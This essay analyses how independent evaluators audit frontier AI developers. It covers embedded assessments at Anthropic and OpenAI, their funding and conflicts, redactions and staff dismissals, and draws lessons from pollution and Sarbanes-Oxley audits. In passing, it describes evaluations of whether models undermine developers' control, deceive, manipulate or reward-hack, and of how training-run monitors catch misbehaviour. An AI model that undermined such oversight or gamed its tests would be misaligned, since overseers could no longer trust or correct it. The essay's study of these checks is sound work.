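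It also depended on measurements that others could repeat and a regulator ready to act on the reports, both of which audits of AI developers often lack. Anyone with the right equipment could put a probe in the same chimney and compare their reading with the auditor's, but nobody can directly measure whether the risk from a model is "very low".

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers began to let outsiders work inside their companies with access closer to an employee's, an arrangement called embedded assessment. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the behaviour behind it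 arose much earlier in development.

Evaluators embedded at a developer can see more, but they also have more to lose if the developer removes them, so the terms of their placement matter a good deal.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work under these terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the team as having company laptops, office space, and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

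OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The table compares the arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | Size or length | What it examines | Terms that affect independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto publication; it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR may say publicly whether it thinks them justified |
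| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |
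| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, one agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Staff work on site and report to both the company and the public |

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each assessment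 needs. An evaluator who wants to follow an unexpected lead may therefore have to request more access, which the METR team at Anthropic has to do less often.

Transluce's six-week assessment is the closest of those at OpenAI to a check of internal assurance. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will review how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). Apollo will look for the behaviour itself. It will first test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to undermine control, using training data, records of changes made during training, and models saved at different stages, all provided by OpenAI.

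Goodfire's role is harder to call independent. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, because the findings go first to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve the training run. If OpenAI also directs that work, it is first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions, though it could still make the models safer. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but readers of an audit should know if the company being assessed might buy the auditor.

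Time limits also affect an auditor's independence, because a developer that dislikes a six-week assessment can decline to arrange another. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for evaluators to escalate what they find.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It does accept many free tokens, the units in which developers meter and sell use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used most of the free tokens for data analysis in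 its assessment of AI research at Anthropic. OpenAI will supply Apollo with the tools and computing power for its tests.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's work will include red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. It can bring far more people than a small nonprofit, but it also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it could lose business if its findings put customers off.

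Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Operational independence will be the hardest criterion to meet, because an embedded evaluator can't do the job without the company's models, computers and staff.

### What Anthropic redacted

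METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was the first large test of such access. It shows that a developer can let an evaluator reach its own conclusion and still control what readers learn. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

That reason is plausible, since a table of how much computing power went into each stage of training would interest any competitor. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers can't try a different interpretation of evidence they haven't seen, so they have only METR's.

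For this assessment, which began in August, Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information. The terms it announced in October are narrower as written. They list what it may redact, and the examples it gave were customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. But the same announcement describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and if the list also includes it, Anthropic could make many of the same redactions again.

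METR's right to describe the redactions is valuable because readers will assume a report is complete if a developer removes a paragraph and nobody may mention it. Here they know that something is missing and that METR's conclusions depend on it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of the investigation, and suggests that Congress ask for the full report. With a subpoena, Congress could read the evidence without Anthropic's permission.

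METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to let them leave the Frontier Risk Report project silently. It also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting their redactions.

METR stands by its conclusions, and none of this means that it wrote anything false. But every decision it describes went in the companies' favour, and no company had to threaten anyone. An evaluator that expects to return next year can decide, without being pressured, which disagreements are worth raising.

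### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

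The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. The researchers could have broken a rule on confidential information, and that rule could have been too strict for people who worked with outside evaluators. For future audits, OpenAI's intent matters less than what its other employees concluded, because an engineer who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe has reason to say little.

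OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, signed five weeks later, bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer might mention, for example, that a team switched off a monitor for a week to speed up a training run. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs, but if the logs were missing too, it would need OpenAI to confirm a fact that would embarrass OpenAI.

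One argument for the rule is that an engineer may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing, which makes the company responsible for what it has confirmed. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that a question went unanswered. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot.

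Still, the rule gives OpenAI some control over which staff accounts the public can read. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, is the harshest published critic of these arrangements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers the title's question with "No." The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

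Gyges's main objection is to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. Accountants have to avoid the appearance of a conflict as well as actual bias, because readers can't know an auditor's state of mind. By that standard the objection is serious, and METR's disclosure doesn't remove the ties.

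The financial argument is more mixed. Gyges points out that free tokens are worth money, perhaps millions of dollars. METR can't spend them on salaries, but without them it would have to pay for its research some other way or do less of it. Gyges also traces METR's funding to donors with ties to Anthropic. METR grew out of an organisation funded by what is now Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded.

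Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof. METR's donation policy bars direct gifts from frontier companies' staff, and it now has a fairly broad range of donors, so the link through RAND seems to me a weaker reason for doubt than the friendships.

An auditor's small size can also limit its independence. Gyges estimates that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. Audit teams are always smaller than their clients, which is why they use sampling. But a team that small has to rely on the company to point it to the right data, which gives the company some influence over the result even if everyone involved means well.

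Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. A bank can't send away its supervisors, who have legal authority. The comparison with banking fairly describes where the evaluators work and what they can read, but not their authority.

On this point, METR's own statements are closer to Gyges's view than to Amodei's. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR also wrote that the pilot for its Frontier Risk Report was not designed to provide robust accountability. It defends its work more modestly, on the grounds that it learns and publishes things that would otherwise stay inside the companies, takes no money from them, and discloses the conflicts it can't remove.

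The record supports that defence up to a point. METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and its November assessment concluded that progress had sped up more than its own staff had expected. METR also drew attention to the redactions, which an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But nobody can tell from these reports what a tougher evaluator would have written. The most direct test would be to follow the method used in Gujarat and give a second team, with no ties to Anthropic, the same access, then compare the two reports.

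Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells assessments, argues that assessors should disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent review of their work. She sees the real test of independence as whether an assessor stands by the evidence when a developer disputes a serious finding or tries to narrow the scope. Stricter rules could bring Schellman more business, but it would have to follow them too. Unlike METR, it is paid by its clients.

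### Would the remedies work?

Brundage and colleagues propose many safeguards for auditors' independence. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would have to follow these rules and might also benefit from them. Proposing these safeguards doesn't show that they work, but some can be compared with what happened in Gujarat.

The Gujarat results support taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Random assignment could work even with few qualified auditors. If a public body drew one of four at random each year, every auditor would have a one in four chance of returning to the same developer, regardless of what its last report said. The larger obstacle is that a developer can refuse an assigned auditor unless the law requires it to grant access. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable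 auditor. That would help in a voluntary system, though the developer would still choose its auditor.

Assigning auditors to developers can also make audits less thorough. A pollution auditor can take a reading from an unfamiliar chimney right away, but an auditor new to a frontier developer may need weeks to learn how its training and monitoring work together. Changing auditors every year could therefore produce independent reports that miss a great deal. Assigning the same team for two or three years would be a sensible compromise.

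**Pooled funding.** Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could pay the auditors. A levy of only 0.1% of revenue would raise at least $500,000 from every company above the Illinois threshold, which is enough, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, for an AAL-1 audit. Larger companies would contribute far more, which could fund deeper audits.

The fund would only help if its managers were independent of the developers. Philanthropic donations already serve as a kind of pool for METR, and Gyges complains that some of the donors had also invested in Anthropic. With a compulsory levy, the source of the money would matter less, because a developer couldn't stop paying after a bad report. The fee also has to cover the work. In Gujarat, auditors on a fixed fee could afford to take real measurements, and a fund that paid too little would get cursory audits even from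 auditors with no reason to lie.

Accreditation can establish that auditors know how to test a model and have agreed to conflict-of-interest rules. Gujarat's auditors needed the pollution board's approval to work, yet under the old system they still cleared most of the factories that were over the pollution limit. Accreditation probably improves auditors' competence more than their honesty, unless someone checks their work and can revoke their accreditation.

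**Cooling-off periods.** An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also include cooling-off periods. These would weaken that incentive but would not address friendships or shared offices. They would also shrink the supply of auditors, since many people who understand frontier training learned it at one of the companies they would be auditing.

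Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. It would check auditors' work, as back-checks did in Gujarat.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem, and reporting it brings a 50% chance of losing a client worth $2 million in future profit. The expected cost of reporting it is then $1 million. If being caught hiding the problem would cost the auditor its accreditation, and with it $10 million, an auditor who cared only about money would report the problem as long as the chance of being caught was above 10%. An inspector that re-examined one audit in five and caught half of the omissions would only just reach 10%. With six developers audited each year, one in five is little more than a single audit, so the inspector could feasibly re-examine more.

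Checking an auditor's work is in one respect easier for AI than for factories, because an inspector can rerun a test on an archived copy of the model the auditor examined, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. The inspector could also check whether the auditor opened the logs it cited and followed up on staff's answers. Rerunning tests couldn't settle whether a risk is "low", and a second opinion may be the best available check on that judgment.

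An inspector would need a legal right to see the unredacted files. With that right, it could have read the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment and told the public whether that evidence supported METR's conclusions, without publishing anything a competitor could use.

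## Why might the prospect of an audit change how a developer tests itself?

An auditor can find out whether a developer tested its models properly, but only when it is too late to change those tests. Staff who expect an audit, however, may work differently from the start. They might test more thoroughly and keep better records, or they might avoid any test whose results they wouldn't want an outsider to read. Economists and lawyers have studied both reactions in other industries, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

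### Reasons to test better

The most obvious reason is fear of exposure. A developer that skips its biology tests may expect an auditor to report the omission, and a fine, bad press or a lost contract to follow. This works only if there is some kind of penalty, because a developer can ignore a critical report that carries no fine and that no customer reads.

Other effects don't depend on a penalty. Staff who will have to show their test logs must write them as they go, and to do that they must decide which version they are testing and what counts as a pass. A tester who has to record the number of failed attacks may notice that the team hasn't tried many attacks.

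A developer with good controls should also pay less for its audit, because under the audit risk model auditors can do less testing of their own once they have evidence that the controls work. But this incentive is weak, because even if good controls halved the price of a $1 million audit, the saving would pay for only a few extra testers.

Customers and insurers could have more influence. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to have an advantage with governments and regulated industries, and insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Their example is an underwriting standard from AIUC, where two of the paper's co-authors work. This incentive doesn't require regulatory fines, but buyers have to care about the audit result. It would hardly affect a developer that isn't trying to sell to businesses, such as Safe Superintelligence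 Inc. Brundage and colleagues also think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, so market pressure may be weakest for the dangers that matter most in a risk report.

An audit could help in court too. After an accident, a judge may ask whether the developer took reasonable care, but there is no settled standard of care for frontier AI. A developer with an audit from before the accident can show that it followed recognised practice at the time, instead of reconstructing its reasons afterwards. This matters only if the developer could be liable. But the report could also hurt the developer. The law firm Cooley, in its advice on the Illinois Act, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation.

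Finally, an audit can help safety staff win arguments inside the company, even without the threat of a fine. A tester who wants two more weeks before a launch has a better case if an outsider will read the company's reasons for refusing. A cybersecurity investigator told Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*) that IT directors use outside experts' written reports to get money from management. In one case, a client's IT team wanted a particular improvement, so the investigators made it the top recommendation in their report.

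Still, a penalty would give safety staff more influence. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that a firm may struggle to convince its employees that it will investigate and punish wrongdoing, because doing so is expensive and happens after the damage is done. Employees have more reason to believe the threat if the firm faces a larger penalty for failing to investigate. An AI developer has the same difficulty with a rule that a failed test blocks a release. Engineers may doubt that managers will enforce the rule against a profitable product unless the company would be penalized for breaking it.

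### A simple model

A small model shows how often audits have to catch missing tests before fear of exposure is enough. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Good internal testing costs the developer *c*. If the developer doesn't test, an audit exposes this with probability *p*, and exposure costs *L*. A developer that cares only about money will test if

pL > c.

Suppose *c* is 20 and *L* is 100. If *p* is 0.1, skipping the tests has an expected cost of 10, so the developer skips them. If *p* is 0.3, the expected cost is 30, so the developer tests. The dividing line is a *p* of 0.2. More frequent audits can make up for less thorough ones. An audit every year that catches missing tests 30% of the time works as well as one every second year that catches them 60% of the time.

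The model also implies that a small fine has little effect. A developer that cared only about Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would spend no more than that on the tests it had promised, even if it was certain to be caught.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) contains a more elaborate model of this kind, in which an auditor checks whether an AI operator has properly removed the influence of data that people asked it to delete. An operator that fails the audit pays a fine and still has to do the deletion, which makes its AI model perform worse. The auditor chooses how hard to look, and gains the fines minus the cost of auditing. An auditor with those incentives would have trouble keeping *p* at 0.3 in the example above, because every developer would then test, leaving no fines to cover the cost of looking. A legal requirement for yearly audits, as in Illinois, avoids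 part of this problem, although the auditor could still look less hard.

Developers also have commercial reasons to test, since a model that deletes customers' files would lose them customers, so some would test even if *p* were zero. An expected audit matters most for tests that mainly protect other people, such as tests of whether a model will help someone make biological weapons.

### When a test creates evidence against the developer

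The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state would never have known about the ethanol if Coors hadn't investigated, but when Coors reported it, the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to explain why firms may prefer not to investigate themselves.

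AI developers face the same problem, because a red team that does its job produces a list of flaws, and the company may not fix all of them. Let *q* be the probability that testing leaves a record of a serious unfixed flaw, and *K* the cost to the developer if an auditor sees that record. Testing now costs *c* plus an expected *pqK*, while not testing still costs *pL*. The developer will test if

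p(L − qK) > c.

With *c* at 20 and *L* at 100 as before, the audits have to catch more as *qK* grows.

| Chance of an unfixed flaw on record (*q*) | Cost if an auditor sees it (*K*) | *qK* | Value of *p* above which the developer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 120 | None |

In the last row, *qK* exceeds *L*, so no amount of auditing will get the developer to test. More audits weaken its incentive to test, because each one is riskier for a developer that has looked for flaws than for one that hasn't. With these numbers, testing stops being worthwhile even before *qK* exceeds *L*, once *qK* reaches 80, because *p* can't be higher than 1.

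For frontier developers, *q* is probably high. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so an honest red team will nearly always have something unfixed to report. *K* can also be high. The Next Web (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over child safety on Facebook and Instagram, after a trial whose evidence included the company's internal documents.

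Meta's critics say the company had already reacted as the model predicts. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), US senators relayed unproven allegations from whistleblowers that Meta's lawyers had altered and blocked research on young people's safety in virtual reality. The lawyers reportedly wanted, among other things, to keep the company from having "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform. Meta replied, in a statement quoted in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), that its lawyers have long worked with research teams and that it is not controversial for them to advise researchers on privilege.

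The model exaggerates the advantage of ignorance because its auditor learns about flaws only from the developer's records. An auditor who also attacks the system may find flaws that the developer never looked for, and the developer would then have to explain both the flaws and the missing tests. Better testing by the auditor therefore reduces what a developer gains by not knowing.

### Two remedies

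One remedy is to treat a missing test as a serious finding in itself, which raises *L*. The other is to protect developers that find flaws and report them in good faith, which lowers *K*. In the last row of the table, if *p* is 0.3, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.3 × (100 − 120) = −6, far below the 20 that testing costs. If *L* rises to 200, the left-hand side becomes 0.3 × (200 − 120) = 24, and the developer tests. If *L* stays at 100 but *K* falls to 25, it becomes 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24, and the developer also tests.

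Pfaff and Sanchirico work out the first remedy for pollution. Suppose a firm causes harm of 100, and the regulator has a 30% chance of detecting it if the firm has investigated and 15% if it hasn't. With a fine of 333, a firm that has investigated expects to pay 100, the full harm, but one that hasn't expects to pay only 50. Raising the fine to 667 for firms that haven't investigated makes both expect to pay 100, so a firm no longer saves money by staying ignorant.

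But a regulator may not know which firms investigated. One solution Pfaff and Sanchirico propose is to base the fine on how the violation came to light. If 70% of the caught firms that investigated are caught with a revealing document, compared with 20% of those that didn't, the regulator can set a much lower fine when it finds such a document. The paper sets the fine at one third of the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one, but the first figure must be a slip, since the paper's probabilities give one and a third times the harm.

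An auditor of an AI developer could apply the same idea to flaws, so that a flaw recorded in the developer's own log would count less against the developer than an equally serious one that only the auditor found. It is also easier to check whether an AI developer tested than whether a factory did, because auditors can compare the list of released models with the test records. They would find it harder to tell a serious test from a token one.

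The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the second approach. Its 1995 policy waived the part of a fine based on the violation's seriousness if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within ten days and corrected it within 60. Repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm didn't qualify. A similar exclusion for AI would leave a developer unprotected for the flaws its lawyers worry about most. But without the exclusion, a company could report a dangerous flaw, release the model anyway and escape the penalty.

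Arlen and Kraakman would combine the two remedies, with high penalties that fall substantially, though not to zero, for firms that monitor their staff, investigate and report what they find. They keep part of the penalty because a firm that could escape all liability by being careful would not pay for all the harm it causes, and so would do too much of a dangerous activity. An AI developer in that position might test every model diligently and still release too many risky models.

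High penalties can backfire if they take no account of a firm's efforts. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of ruinous punishment may discourage professional firms from monitoring for misconduct at all. Some people have proposed protecting AI developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits, but Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

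### Keeping findings from the auditor

A developer may also run the test and keep the result from the auditor. Attorney-client privilege lets companies keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court, and American companies often extend it to technical work by having a law firm hire the technicians. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, about how this works in cybersecurity.

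After a breach, lawyers often told the investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations that the client might not follow. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Well-defended companies were more likely to get a full report, while some lawyers avoided one when security had been very poor. Anyone who read only the written reports would therefore get a much too favourable impression of the breached companies' security.

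Security tests carried out before any breach are closer to a developer's red teaming. Lawyers doubted they could keep the reports of these tests confidential, so some toned them down. One lawyer who received a terrible assessment told the technicians to leave it as a draft. However, most interviewees thought the risk that companies would stop testing was more theoretical than real, because preventing a breach was worth far more than avoiding an awkward document. This is some evidence against the bleakest version of the model, and it suggests that an expected audit may be more likely to distort what developers write down than to stop them from testing.

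Keeping findings out of writing still harms the developer's own work. Investigators interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues said their recommendations were too detailed to pass on by word of mouth, and that the employee who heard them might soon leave. Lawyers who relayed technical advice often got it wrong. A red team that reported to engineers only in conversation would have similar trouble, and nobody could later check whether the engineers had fixed everything.

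Cooley advises frontier developers to keep consistent records of their tests and to review the role of privilege in audits. Both make sense for a client, but privilege could keep auditors from seeing many of those records. The financial auditors' rule that a missing record counts as a failure would help, because it removes the advantage of writing nothing down. For cybersecurity, Schwarcz and colleagues propose a more generous rule that would keep the investigation confidential but require companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis from it. An AI developer could similarly keep a frank internal memo private while giving auditors the raw logs and the list of flaws.

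### Certificates as signals

A certificate can reward good testing even if nobody gets fined for bad testing. Buyers can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, and Brundage and colleagues note that the careless one can make similar claims at lower cost. A certificate solves this problem if careful developers can get it for much less than careless ones can. Economists call such a certificate a signal.

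Suppose a certificate brings in extra business worth 50. A developer that already tests well would pay 20 for the audit, while one that tests badly would have to spend 80 because it would first need to build a testing programme. Only the good developer applies, so buyers can rely on the certificate to distinguish the two, but neither developer's testing has improved. If the certificate were worth 90, the weaker developer would find it worthwhile to build the programme, and the certificate would then change how it tests.

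The signal fails if the weaker developer can get the certificate without building anything. If the certifier reads only written procedures, a consultant could supply them to either company, perhaps at a cost of 20 for one and 25 for the other. Both would apply, and buyers would learn nothing from the certificate. Both might still keep paying for it, because a company without one would look suspicious. The signal also fails if a weak developer can shop around for a lenient certifier.

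A requirement that is hard to fake, such as repeating a sample of last year's tests, makes an audit harder to pass for a company that didn't test than for one that did. A company that ran the tests can hand over the logs in an afternoon, while one that didn't would have to invent them and hope that the auditor's results matched. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the management system, so it is more useful for identifying companies with no testing programme than for telling good programmes from mediocre ones.

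### Narrow claims and tests for the checklist

A developer that expects an audit can also make it easier to pass by claiming only what is easy to prove, such as that a safeguard exists. Online platforms' risk assessments in the EU already contain such claims. TikTok's assessment listed a tool that lets teenagers and their parents limit screen time, and an auditor who checked only that the tool existed would have had no objection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that neither the assessment nor the outside audit considered whether such tools worked. Documents from American lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams expected time-management tools to do little about harmful use by minors. The same lawsuits revealed that Snap and YouTube internally study the risks of features such as autoplay. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found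 that they rarely disclose those risks in their public assessments.

Checklists can also draw effort away from whatever isn't on them. Suppose a red team has 1,000 hours to cover 40 dangers and would normally spend 25 hours on each. If it learns that the auditor always checks the same ten, it can spend 100 hours on each of those and none on the other 30. The developer's audit results would improve while most of the dangers went untested.

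The auditor could instead draw ten of the 40 at random after testing ends, giving each danger a 25% chance of being checked. Suppose testing for one danger costs 20, exposure costs 100 and the auditor always notices a missing test. Skipping a test would then cost the developer 25 on average, so all 40 would be worth testing, though the auditor does no more checks than before. The auditor would need the expertise to check any of the 40, and the draw wouldn't help with a danger nobody had thought to list.

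## Have developers and other firms improved their internal controls when audits came?

The first legal duty to have a frontier developer's safety work audited begins in 2028, so most of the evidence comes from industries where outsiders have checked firms' internal work for years. Firms in those industries spend more on their controls when they expect an audit, but researchers have found it harder to show that the work itself improves.

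### Audits of financial controls

The closest precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404(a), the managers of every listed company must assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. Under Section 404(b), an outside auditor must test the controls and attest to the managers' assessment. Smaller companies are exempt from 404(b) but not 404(a), according to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office. For most of the period that researchers have studied, the main threshold for this exemption was a public float (the value of the shares that outside investors hold) of $75 million.

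This exemption lets researchers compare two groups of companies. Both groups assess their own controls, but only one expects an auditor to check the assessment.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied how often companies exempt from internal control audits misreport whether their controls are effective. freewritings.law (2018), a legal blog, puts their sample at 5,302 exempt firms. Of those that told investors their controls were effective, about 9.3% had ineffective ones, and the researchers estimated that an audit would lower this to 5.8%.

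The exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Ge and her co-authors compared this saving with $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that left their control problems unfixed. They also estimated that investors' unawareness of the problems delayed $935 million in market value declines. That figure overstates the loss to society, because the shares would have fallen anyway and people who sold before the fall gained what the buyers lost. The $719 million matters more for AI because it suggests that some firms would have repaired their controls if an auditor had looked. But the researchers couldn't observe the true state of any company's controls, so the $719 million and $935 million figures both depend on their inference about which companies had misreported.

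Jenny McCallen, Roy Schmardebeck, Jonathan Shipman and Robert Whited reached a less favourable conclusion, which they summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019. They compared companies on either side of the $75 million line from 2004 to 2015, using only those with a float between $25 million and $125 million. This is fairer than comparing large companies with small ones, because a company worth $80 million isn't very different from one worth $70 million, except that the larger one usually has to have the audit.

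The audited companies paid about 50% more in audit fees and spent about 25% more on selling, general and administrative expenses, the accounting category that includes most work on controls. But the researchers found no evidence that the audited companies' accounts were more reliable. The audited companies' reports of weak controls also predicted later corrections to the accounts no better than the exempt companies' reports did.

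The two studies partly measure different things, since a company can describe its controls more honestly without producing better accounts. But they are hard to reconcile completely, because if exempt companies were hiding many more weaknesses, their reports should have been worse at predicting which accounts would turn out wrong. The comparison at the $75 million threshold also provides little evidence about the smallest companies, where controls may be weakest.

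### What happened when the audit requirement was lifted

In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, exempted most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from audits of their internal controls. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (2019, last revised November 2024), McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared changes at these companies with changes at companies just above the revenue limit. They found no evidence that serious control weaknesses, misstatements or suspicious accounting adjustments became more common among the newly exempt companies. Few of these companies kept buying the audit voluntarily, so most apparently thought it cost more than it was worth to them.

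This is the best of the newer tests, but it is weaker evidence against audits than it first appears. A company that no longer expects an auditor may look less hard for weaknesses and so report fewer. Misstatements are a better measure, though they can take years to come to light. These companies had also already built their controls under the old rule. Maintaining a control costs less than building one, so ending an audit requirement may have a much smaller effect than introducing one, and most AI developers are still building their controls.

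*To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers* (Brown, Elayan and colleagues, 2016) found that the few companies that paid for an audit they could avoid were more likely to have effective controls and strong performance, and interpreted the voluntary audit as a signal to investors. Comparing these volunteers with other companies would therefore make the audit look more effective than it is. Comparing Anthropic, which invited METR in, with a developer that invited nobody will have the same problem.

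People who work with the Act tend to report more benefit from it than outcome studies find. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers and reported that surveys of informed people suggested financial reporting had improved. GAO cites a 2023 survey of 14 biotechnology executives who thought the audits improved their controls. These people can see what happens inside companies, which researchers working from databases can't, but they also have a motive to believe that years of expensive work achieved something.

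### Preparing for the auditor

In accounting, there is some direct evidence that companies prepare before an audit requirement applies to them. GAO followed audit fees at 98 companies as they lost their exemption. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year the requirement began to apply, but they had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before. Audit committee members, academics and an auditing firm told GAO that companies sometimes pay their auditor to check their controls early, before the result counts. Growing companies pay higher fees anyway, so not all of the $80,000 went to preparation.

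Companies also seem to spend more on controls when auditors look more closely. In 2009 and 2010, the gap in administrative spending between audited and exempt companies shrank until it was no longer statistically significant, and the gap in audit fees narrowed too. Regulators worried that companies had stopped paying attention to their controls, and from 2010 they pressed auditors to test controls more rigorously. By 2011 both gaps had returned to roughly their early levels. This fits the simple model of deterrence, in which the same legal requirement has more effect when companies are more likely to be caught breaking it. However, administrative spending covers far more than controls, and the financial crisis could have affected companies just above the audit threshold differently from those just below it.

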